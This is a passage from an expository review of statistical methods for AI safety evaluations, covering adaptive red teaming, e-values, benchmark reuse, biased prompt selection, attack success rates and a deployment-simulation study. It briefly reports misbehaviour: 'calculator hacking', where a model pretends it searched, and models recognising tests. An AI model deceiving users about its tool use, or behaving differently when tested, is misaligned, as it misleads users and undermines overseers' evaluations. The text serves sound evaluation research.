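In a tree procedure, the evaluator has to make this correction separately at every node she tests, because a judge can be accurate on weapons advice and poor at recognising deception. The 500 labels per model would give each block 125 labels, but each behaviour only about 20. The paper sets 15 labels as an absolute minimum and recommends at least 30. The evaluator could correct the block tests with these labels, but she would need more before reporting a finding about any single behaviour. If the prompts come from templates, she also has to cluster the corrected standard errors by template, since these methods assume independent prompts.

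## Adaptive red teaming, early stopping and repeated use

The tests described so far assume that the evaluator chose her prompts, sample sizes and blocks before she saw any results. But red teamers, who search for requests that make a model misbehave, usually read each answer, reword the request and stop when they have found enough failures. *CART* (2026) describes an automated version of this process, in which a challenger writes a probe, the target model responds, a judge evaluates the response, and later probes build on the history of the run.

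Results can influence four of the evaluator's or developer's decisions, and each undermines a different guarantee.

| Decision that depends on results | What fails | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt to try next | Estimates of average failure rates | A test that no prompt got worse, with fresh answers and a fixed number of flips |
| When to stop | Ordinary p-values, which assume a fixed sample size | E-values |
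| Which behaviours to put in a block | The block's p-value, and with it the tree's error rate | Testing the block on new answers, or closed testing planned in advance |
| How to change the next model version | Claims that the new version is safer on other prompts | New prompts, or strict limits on what the developer learns |

### Choosing prompts from past answers

Suppose the null hypothesis is that no prompt got worse. A flip is a prompt on which exactly one of the two models fails. Under the null hypothesis, as in the label-swapping test, the new model is the one that fails in each flip with at most a 50% chance. This is true of every prompt, including one that a red teamer picks because of earlier answers, so her search cannot raise that chance. If she decides in advance to stop after 20 flips, and the new model fails in 16 and the old model in 4, the p-value is the chance of at least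 16 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.006.

The argument holds only if each comparison uses a fresh pair of answers. Suppose both models fail on 10% of attempts at every prompt. A red teamer attacks the new model until it fails, then gives the prompt that worked to the old model, which usually refuses. If she counts the failure that led her to the prompt, every flip will count against the new model, although the two are equally safe. She has to run the prompt again on both models and count only the new answers. When the attack is a long conversation, she can run the same attack program against both models and compare the outcomes.

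She also has to fix the number of flips, because fixing the number of prompts isn't enough. If she had 200 prompts and an early lead against the new model, she could fill the rest with harmless requests that neither model ever fails. That would preserve the lead, so she would in effect have chosen when to stop.

Adaptive red teaming biases estimates of average failure rates. Suppose there are ten ways of wording a request for weapons advice, and the new model fails on 45% of attempts with one wording and 5% with each of the others. Its average failure rate is 9%. A red teamer who finds the weak wording and spends half her prompts on it will observe a rate of about 25%.

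Adaptive prompt selection also invalidates comparisons of average failure rates. If a new model's failure rate is up from 2% to 8% on half of the prompts and down from 8% to 2% on the other half, its average is unchanged. But a red teamer who concentrates on the first half will find that the new model did worse in 81% of the results that differ between the two models. She can claim that the new model is worse on some prompts, but not that it is worse on average.

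### Stopping when a result appears

An ordinary p-value is valid for one look at a sample whose size does not depend on the results. Suppose the two models are equally safe, and the red teamer calculates the p-value after every flip and stops as soon as it is at or below 0.05. She has almost a 10% chance of a false alarm within 20 flips, and the chance grows with more flips. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that if she sets no limit on the number of flips, she will eventually reject the true null with probability 1.

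Repeatedly checking a leaderboard also raises the error rate. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that once the analyst takes earlier results into account, the probability that a true null's p-value falls below α may exceed α. One solution is to schedule a few looks at the data in advance and use a stricter significance level at each, as drug trials often do. Red teamers who cannot plan their looks need a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever they stop.

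### Testing by betting

An *e-value* is a statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 unit and betting against the null. If the null is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so she cannot expect to make money.

Suppose the gambler stakes half her money on each flip, betting that the new model is the one that failed. Her money is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new model failed and by 0.5 if only the old one did. Under the null, each outcome against the new model has a probability of at most 1/2, so the expected multiplier is at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. After 16 flips against the new model and 4 against the old, she has

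1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 656.8 × 0.0625 ≈ 41.

By Ville's inequality (1939), if the null is true, the probability that her money *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, so the evaluator can reject the null at 41. She can check after every flip, choose each prompt based on earlier answers and stop whenever she likes. Statisticians call a running total with this property an *e-process*.

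She can also resume later, which Brannath and Fischer call optional continuation. If she runs out of time with 12 units, she can collect fresh answers next month and continue from 12. Two more flips against the new model would take her to 27. If she had stopped with a p-value of 0.08 instead, she could not simply add data and recalculate.

The drawback is lower power when the sample size is fixed anyway. With 15 flips against the new model and 5 against the old, the ordinary p-value is 0.021, significant at 0.05, but the gambler has only 13.7 units and needs 20.

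The size of the bet also matters. In block A of the invented suite, if both models failed on the same five prompts, 103 flips count against the new model and 55 against the old. Staking half the money each time gives 38 units, but staking 30% gives about 1,650. The evaluator has to choose the stake before each flip, so she cannot pick the best one afterwards. Khosravi and Huo divide the money equally among five gamblers who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. In block A, this gives about 290 units without the evaluator having to guess the right stake.

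The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an evaluator can use e-values in Meinshausen's procedure. The root then needs 1/0.05 = 20 units, a block needs 1/0.0125 = 80 and a single behaviour needs 24/0.05 = 480. Block A passes with its 290 units. But if both models also failed on five shared prompts in each of the other blocks, no constant stake would give the root more than about 11 units, and testing would stop at the root. Using four separate trees avoids this problem, as it did with correlated prompts.

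### Betting on 24 behaviours

After 16 flips against 4, the gambler has 41 units. That is enough if she is testing a single behaviour, but if the behaviour is one of 24, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 units to 480. She could keep going, and a total of 24 flips against 5 would give her about 526 units.

Hartog and Lei show how closed testing can lower this threshold. They test each group of behaviours by averaging its e-values, which gives another e-value however the behaviours depend on one another. The evaluator rejects the null for a single behaviour if every group that includes it has an average of at least 1/α. Testing millions of groups is unnecessary, because the result is the same as comparing the behaviour's own e-value with

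1/α + Σ (1/α − eⱼ),

where the sum covers the behaviours whose e-values eⱼ are below 1/α. If the other 23 behaviours each have an e-value of 1, the threshold is 20 + 23 × 19 = 457, slightly below 480. If the other five in block A each have 15 instead, it falls to 20 + 5 × 5 + 18 × 19 = 387. Evidence about related behaviours therefore helps even when it is not significant by itself. A Bonferroni correction would ignore it.

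The probability that the procedure rejects a true null at any point in the run is at most α, so an evaluator does not have to withdraw a valid rejection if the evidence later weakens.

The gain over Holm's procedure can be small. Hartog and Lei simulated a sequential test of 50 cartoon captions, using real ratings from a *New Yorker* contest. Averaging e-values led to an earlier first rejection in 79% of simulations, but saved only about 1% of the votes on average. They conclude that with a fixed sample and good p-values, combining e-values better generally does not make up for the power lost by using them in the individual tests. An evaluator who will run all 4,800 prompts regardless should therefore use ordinary p-values and look at the results only once. E-values are worth the lost power when each answer takes a lot of work, for example because an expert has to read it, or when nobody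 can say in advance how long the search will last.

### What passing an adaptive audit shows

Finding a failure shows that a model is not robust, but failing to find one might only mean that the search was poor. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by testing two null hypotheses at once:

- The *model's null* is that the model has no failure mode: every group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the total has an average score of at least q.
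- The *auditor's null* is that her search strategy will find a failing group within a budget of m cases, and that every group it selects from then on will also score below q.

At each step, the auditor chooses a group of inputs, draws a random case from it and scores the answer. To test the model's null, she bets that the group's true score is below q. Suppose q is 85% and she bets that the true score is 70%. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a correct one by 0.70/0.85 = 0.82. Eight wrong answers in 20 cases would turn one unit into about 25, enough to reject the model's null and report a failure mode. As with a rejected block, this doesn't identify which group scores below q.

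The auditor tests her own null with the opposite bet, starting at case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has at most 5% power, so she has to wait. The audit ends when either bet reaches 20 units. The two tests need no Bonferroni correction because at most one of the nulls can be true, since the auditor can find a failing group only if one exists.

Rejecting the auditor's null means only that the model passed this audit. To conclude that the model has no failure mode, we also have to assume that the auditor is strong enough that, whenever a failing group exists, her search eventually settles on groups that score below q. Under this assumption, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit. A real audit has a finite budget, so the assumption can make passing more informative but cannot make it proof. Zhou and colleagues warn against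 claiming general robustness after a weak audit.

Their first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system whose accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics but lower in chemistry, by an amount that varied between settings. They ran 100 simulations for each setting, with at most 250 cases per audit. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small model after each answer to predict where the system would fail, was much more likely to detect the problem than auditors that followed a fixed plan, which often passed the faulty system. An auditor that knew where the fault was could finish after 15 to 25 cases. When the simulated system had no fault, no method reported one, but better auditors needed more cases to pass it.

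The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor was not told which categories were weak, but it sampled them more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

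These small samples depend on thresholds that are far too loose for serious harms. With q at 85%, even an auditor who makes the boldest bet needs 19 correct answers in a row, counted from case m, to pass the model. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, she needs 299, the same number as in the ordinary fixed-sample test. Showing that a model exceeds the limit can take far fewer answers. At the 1% limit, if she bets on a 5% failure rate, each failure multiplies her capital by 5, so three failures in 20 answers would give her about 62 units. A few dozen prompts can therefore be enough for an adaptive audit to find harm, but not to certify that a model meets a strict safety limit.

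The auditor also has to draw cases at random from the group she chose. Red teamers usually write the prompts themselves, and Zhou and colleagues say the conclusions then apply to the prompts the auditor's method tends to produce.

### Forming blocks after seeing the failures

Suppose no behaviour in the invented suite got worse. After the run, the evaluator picks the six behaviours with the largest increases, calls them a block and pools their results. The six largest of 24 independent z-values add up to about 7.3 on average, so the block's z is about 7.3/√6 = 3.0, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.001. Meinshausen's procedure would usually reject the null for this block at its level of 0.0125, even though the null is true.

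The evaluator could correct for all the blocks she might have formed, but 24 behaviours can form 134,596 groups of six, so the Bonferroni level would be about 0.0000004.

Closed testing does better because it already tests every group. Hartog and Lei describe how it gives a lower bound on the number of false nulls in any set of hypotheses, with all the bounds holding at once with probability at least 1 − α. An evaluator who planned closed testing in advance can therefore choose a group after seeing the results. The earlier conclusion that at least two behaviours in block A got worse would still hold if she had noticed the block only after seeing the results.

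### Exploring on one set and confirming on another

A simpler remedy works for any kind of search. The evaluator explores freely, writes down the claim, the prompts and the test, and then collects new data. The new data could not have influenced her choices, so ordinary p-values and all the tree procedures are valid again.

Suppose she uses 100 of the 200 prompts for each behaviour to look for patterns, and notices the increases in block A. She then makes a single claim about those six behaviours and tests it on their remaining 600 prompts at the full 0.05 level. If the true failure rates rose from 5% to 9%, this test has about 86% power. A block test planned in advance, using all 1,200 prompts at the 0.0125 level, has about 95%. Splitting the data reduces her power, and reduces it further if she picks the wrong behaviours from the exploration half, but she doesn't have to know the right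 blocks beforehand.

Red teamers can often avoid splitting the prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt again. They can fix the list of successful attacks, then run each one several times on both models in fresh sessions. The results support claims about those attacks, but claims about a wider set of attacks need new prompts.

Red teamers should also attack the old and new models equally hard while exploring. If each model has its own weak spots and they search only the new one, their list will contain mostly the new model's weaknesses. The confirmation run will then correctly show that the new model is worse on the listed attacks, but searching only the old model could have produced the opposite result.

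### Reusing a suite over many versions

Developers run the same suite on successive versions of a model and change the model in response to the results. If each version is tested on fresh answers, and the tests are corrected for the number of versions, they remain valid for showing that a version got worse on those prompts. They don't support the claim that an improvement extends to other prompts, because a developer who fixes the failures in a suite may have taught the model to handle those prompts and little else. Reusing a suite therefore tends to make models look safer than they are.

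Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three causes of false progress: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and designing later candidates in response to earlier results on the same data. Corrections for multiple testing can account for the first two but not the third, because the candidates then depend on the test data.

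Methods for reusing test sets limit what the developer learns about them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which has access to the developer's training set and to a holdout set hidden from the developer. When the developer asks for an average, such as a failure rate, the algorithm compares the average on the two sets. If the two values roughly agree, it returns the training value, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gave explicit confidence bounds for these answers.

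In the same year as Thresholdout, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. The number of test items it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. This may also explain why ordinary leaderboards have remained fairly reliable. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

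They also show why this reassurance may not apply to a suite that tests many behaviours. A submission reveals new information only if it sets a record when there is one overall score, but far more submissions can set a record when there are many scores and many ways of weighting them. For k submissions, the required test set size still grows with log k if the number of criteria stays fixed. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the worst-case size grows with √k. For 10,000 submissions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100, ignoring constant factors.

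Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and merging the ones that scored well. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the merged system falsely came first in 48.5% of trials, averaged across the benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also revealed the score on each task for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. These attacks were deliberate, and we don't yet know how often ordinary development causes the same problem. It could well be common, since *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common practice.

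### Telling the developer only pass or fail

The strictest limit on feedback is to tell the developer only whether a version passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied this for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. If the developer learns nothing else about the test data, each new version can depend on it only through the earlier decisions. Ten rounds of pass or fail therefore allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible tests, one for each possible sequence of earlier decisions. Correcting for all of them controls the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version, even though the developer adapts.

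Even with this correction, reusing prompts takes fewer than writing new ones for each version. To certify a failure rate below 1% for one behaviour at level 0.05/1,023, an evaluator needs 988 prompts without a failure and can reuse them for all ten versions. With new prompts each time and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, she would need 528 per version, or 5,280 in total. Feng, Pennello and colleagues make the correction less strict by drawing the possible tests as a graph, in which an approved version passes its α to the tests that would follow. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more good modifications than earlier methods.

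Sun and colleagues use the same idea without fixing the number of rounds. They compare each candidate with the current system by counting flips, and divide α among all possible histories, giving more to early rounds. With one candidate per round, the first test has an error allowance of 0.0125. The tenth test's allowance is 0.0002 if no earlier candidate passed, but only 0.0000003 if three did, because three of nine candidates can pass in 84 different ways.

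They tested the method on a system that repeatedly modified a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, using the same 2,000 test items throughout. Over 30 runs, accepting whichever candidate looked best let through 75 false improvements, nearly a fifth of the changes accepted. The new method accepted none, and its final accuracy gain was almost the same, 7.02 points compared with 7.04. An even Bonferroni split also avoided false improvements but gained only 2.35 points. The task was far simpler than training a language model to be safe, so these results show that the method can work but not what a laboratory would give up by using it.

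The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sees the scores or reads the failed answers, which developers usually need to do to fix a problem. A laboratory can randomly divide its prompts into an open part for development and a sealed part for release decisions. Developers can study every failure in the open part, while the evaluator reports only pass or fail on the sealed part and replaces that part if any of its prompts leak.

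## Hand-picked prompts and what a result generalises to

Safety teams often choose prompts because they are difficult, so the prompts may not resemble what users ask. Sealing part of the suite stops a developer from training on it but does not make the prompts more representative. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits false claims only about the prompts in the suite, or at most about prompts produced in the same way. Even if block A did get worse, that may be little evidence of how often the new model fails in ordinary use.

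Suppose red teamers wrote the 1,200 prompts in block A, and only one real request in 1,000 is as difficult. From the old model to the new one, the failure rate rose from 5% to 9% on these difficult requests but fell from 0.10% to 0.05% on all others. The old model's overall failure rate is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.10% = 0.105%, and the new model's is 0.001 × 9% + 0.999 × 0.05% = 0.059%. The new model therefore fails 44% less often in use, even though it is worse on difficult requests. Adding more prompts like those in block A would only make the evaluator more certain that the new model is worse on difficult requests.

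### A fixed suite and a wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things a score can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

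The failure rate on the 200 weapons prompts needs a different margin of error from the failure rate on all prompts of this kind. As in Miller's split of the variance, extra answers to the same prompts remove only part of the error in the second rate. Suppose the new model has a 45% chance of failing on each of 40 prompts and never fails on the other 160, which averages 9%. With ten answers to each prompt, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the rate on these 200 prompts and 1.4 points for the rate on all prompts of this kind. More answers per prompt could never bring the second standard error below 1.3 points.

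Evaluators often use a simpler formula, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

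log(p/(1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty.

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. She then averages p over that distribution, not just over the questions in the benchmark. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave estimates similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the statistical model's assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, though the analyst can partly check these against the data.

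The fitted difficulties also give a reason to doubt hand-picking. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. A red teamer's idea of a difficult prompt may be just as unreliable.

Results from a mixed model generalise only to questions like those in the benchmark. If red teamers wrote the prompts to cause failures, the results generalise to other prompts written to cause failures, not to ordinary ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the assumptions needed to infer a model's expected error from its benchmark score. The test data must be independent of the models, large enough, and drawn independently from one distribution. Hand-picked prompts are not random draws from ordinary use, and prompts chosen because one of the tested models failed on them are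 not independent of that model.

Results may not carry over to other benchmarks either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated a generalizability coefficient, which ranges from 0, if differences between models would not persist at all under other benchmarks and scaffolds, to 1, if they would persist fully. The estimate from five models was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these data don't support a general safety ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes a separate term for this kind of variation in a mixed-effects model of 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks. Adding tasks to one benchmark cannot reduce this variation, because the new tasks share whatever is peculiar to that benchmark.

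### Drawing prompts at random

To estimate how often a model fails in use, an evaluator needs a *probability sample*, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) recommend such samples for any evaluation that reports results by category and show what can happen without one.

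They used the PRISM dataset (unrelated to the activation study of the same name), in which people rated 68,371 model responses from 1 to 100. Since every response had a rating, they knew the true average in each of 63 categories. They then drew samples in which responses that users had chosen over the alternatives were 0.54 times as likely to appear as rejected ones. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and rejected ones 54.1. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time, even though the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample was only about 0.03 in size.

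A rough calculation shows why more data did not help. If a third of the responses in a category are hand-picked, the average rating falls by about 3.3 points. When 10% of the responses were sampled without bias, the typical error was about 2.5 points. With the bias added, a 95% interval would contain the true average about 74% of the time. Doubling the sample reduces the typical error to about 1.7 points, but the interval would then contain the true average only about 50% of the time, because it narrows around the wrong value.

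Prediction-powered inference, which corrects an AI judge with human labels, does not solve the problem. If the labelled answers are a biased selection, the correction has the same bias. The evaluator cannot detect this bias from the labelled answers alone.

An evaluator can concentrate on difficult prompts and still estimate the overall failure rate, as long as she records the selection probabilities. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations concern weapons. She samples half of these and 1% of the others, and finds 100 failures among the 5,000 weapons conversations and one among the other 9,900. The raw failure rate is 101/14,900, or 0.68%, which is more than 20 times the estimated rate for the full million. Each weapons conversation in the sample represents two, and each of the others represents 100, so the estimated total is 100 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 300 failures, or 0.03%.

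A random subset of a hand-written suite gives a good estimate of the score on the whole suite, but not of the failure rate in use, because it represents only the prompts in that suite.

### Prompts selected by earlier failures

Developers also build test sets from prompts on which earlier models failed. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how a similar practice affects the scores of the models used to select the tasks. In one set of simulations, a coding benchmark included only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models could solve. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had replaced it on the panel.

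A panel member's vote decides the outcome only when the other votes leave a task at the threshold. The task is then kept only if the member failed it, so a member's own vote can never raise its score. This penalty for panel members fell to 0.39 points with 96 models on the panel. Members still lost 1.24 points when Li scored the models on answers to a different prompt format, which had played no part in the selection.

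An evaluator who selects prompts on which the old model failed has in effect used a panel of one model, so the bias in the new model's favour could be well above 4 points. Li studied coding and general knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured the penalty on safety prompts. Some of the penalty may also apply to the new model, because Li found a penalty of 0.66 points for models that were not on the panel but belonged to a family that made up half of it.

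Selection does not always change which model scores higher. Li audited ten benchmarks and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the items or queries they were supposed to represent. On one of them, which tests predictions of links between word meanings, Li restored the excluded items and compared 15 pairs of models. Only one pair changed order, and only on one of two metrics. Selection may therefore affect rankings less than failure rates, though one benchmark about word meanings is weak evidence for this. Li recommends that developers name the population they want to describe, publish a selection rule that others can reproduce, and disclose which models they used in the selection.

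### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teamers commonly report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They consider a comparison meaningful if it has both *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and *measurement validity*, meaning that the observed rates measure those quantities accurately.

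Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. The second generated only one response. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of producing at least one in 392 attempts. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the number of attempts.

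Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, using highly random sampling. They got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, but the figures suggest that a sophisticated attack may add little beyond repeating the request.

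The same mistake would make the invented suite's results meaningless. Suppose both models fail on 5% of attempts, but the evaluator tries each prompt once on the old model and ten times on the new one. If the attempts are independent, the new model will fail at least once on about 40% of prompts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Every procedure in the tree would confirm the difference without showing that it came from the number of attempts.

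A measurement can be invalid even when the counting is consistent. The 160 requests were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one request out of ten. A model that answers such requests has a high attack success rate without being dangerous.

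Judge errors that differ between models also distort these rates, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an invented example from the paper, two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for example, if the judge flags 76% of one model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the other's. Evaluators should therefore report both kinds of judge error for each model.

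### Simulating deployment with real conversations

OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026) replaces hand-picked prompts with a random sample of real ones. The researchers drew user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with their forecasts.

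The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Even a uniform sample therefore represents only part of ChatGPT's use.

For GPT-5.4 they registered three hypotheses in advance:

- **H1**: the simulation predicts failure rates better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates will continue.
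- **H2**: it predicts them better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour.
- **H3**: no new type of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT at or above a rate of about 0.003%.

To test H1 and H2, they calculated how much better or worse the simulation did in each category, then flipped the signs of these differences in every possible combination, much like swapping labels on whole templates. H1 covered all 20 categories, and H2 covered the nine that had Challenging Prompts.

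| Forecast | p-value for H1 | p-value for H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release, 6 March 2026 | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| Revised after release, before anyone saw the outcomes, 20 April | 0.199 | 0.0059 |
| Corrected after the researchers saw the outcomes | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

The final results do not support H1. The p-value for H2 is below 0.05, but the researchers state that the result "should not be described as confirmatory", because they had found and corrected errors after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, the corrections made their method look worse. H2 would also have failed under a stricter multiplicity plan. Its p-value is above 0.025, the Bonferroni threshold for two tests, and serial gatekeeping would not have tested H2 at all, because H1 was registered as the primary hypothesis and was not supported.

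The descriptive results are more favourable to the simulation. Across three changes of model, it correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts. The simulation's advantage shrinks when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 for Challenging Prompts.

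One of the misses closely resembles the invented example at the start of this section. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. An evaluator could correctly report that the new model did worse on Challenging Prompts, and readers would wrongly conclude that it also failed more often in real use.

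Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were much closer to the rate for real ones. This is another reason not to treat failure rates on hand-written prompts as forecasts, although it doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the models' answers.

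### The claim about new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit for H3 found no new type of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, which is consistent with the hypothesis. To turn this into a familywise claim, the researchers assumed there were at most ten new types and divided the 5% error allowance among them, giving 0.5% to each. They also assumed that the conversations were sampled independently and that the audit would catch any type occurring at least ten times in the sample.

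Under these assumptions, the threshold is 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. A type of misbehaviour that occurs at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that at least one of ten such types appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

The weakest assumption is that the audit is perfect. If it had a 10% chance of overlooking each type that appeared often enough, and there were ten such types, it would miss at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The only evidence for its sensitivity is that it found one behaviour when the researchers applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1. In this behaviour, called *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is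 limited, because the behaviour was fairly common.

H3 also concerns conversations after the release. It supports a claim about GPT-5.4 as people used it over two weeks in March 2026, but OpenAI could not have used it to certify the model before release.

### Real prompts in an unrealistic environment

Calculator hacking also produced the study's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

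Most of the large errors remained when the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, which removes any difference in the prompts. The choice of conversations was therefore not the main cause. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the tools behave. Without these differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how the model behaves in the simulation, but this may be far from how it behaves in use.

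New models can also change what people use them for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. A sample of earlier, shorter conversations could hardly have represented those tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour from simulated internal coding sessions. This approach may narrow the gap between tests and actual use, but only for uses that already exist.

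Outside evaluators also cannot sample a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. In the deployment study, forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. They are useful for rough estimates, but too inaccurate to support a claim that a failure rate rose by half.

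### When finding one failure is enough

Many red teamers would object that they want to know whether a dangerous failure exists, not how often it occurs. A representative sample is a poor way to find a rare failure. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming but criticise comparisons of rates.

The objection is correct for claims of existence. If the null hypothesis is that a model *never* gives usable weapons advice, one real example refutes it, no matter how the red teamer found the prompt or how many others she tried. The result needs no correction for multiple testing, but someone has to confirm that the judge didn't flag the example by mistake.

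Random samples also tend to miss rare, catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so if one wording reliably produces instructions for a weapon, its rarity in ordinary conversations offers little protection. The OpenAI researchers recommend continued stress testing for such risks, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulation as a complement to red teaming.

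For more common harms, knowing that a model sometimes produces them is not informative enough. All 20 categories in OpenAI's study occurred in real conversations with GPT-5.4, at rates from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. A red teamer might show that the model sometimes fabricates facts, but its predecessor did too. To decide whether to release the new model, the developer needs to know whether it fabricates facts more often.

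The objection also fails when red teamers use their results to rank models or treat an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety. As with adaptive audits, an unsuccessful search is informative only if the searcher would probably have found a failure had one existed.

| Claim | Prompts that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model can give weapons advice | Any prompt that produces one confirmed failure |
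| The new model does worse on these attacks | A fixed list, with fresh answers and the same number of attempts for both models |
| The new model is easier to attack in general | Attacks sampled from a defined population, with equal effort against both models |
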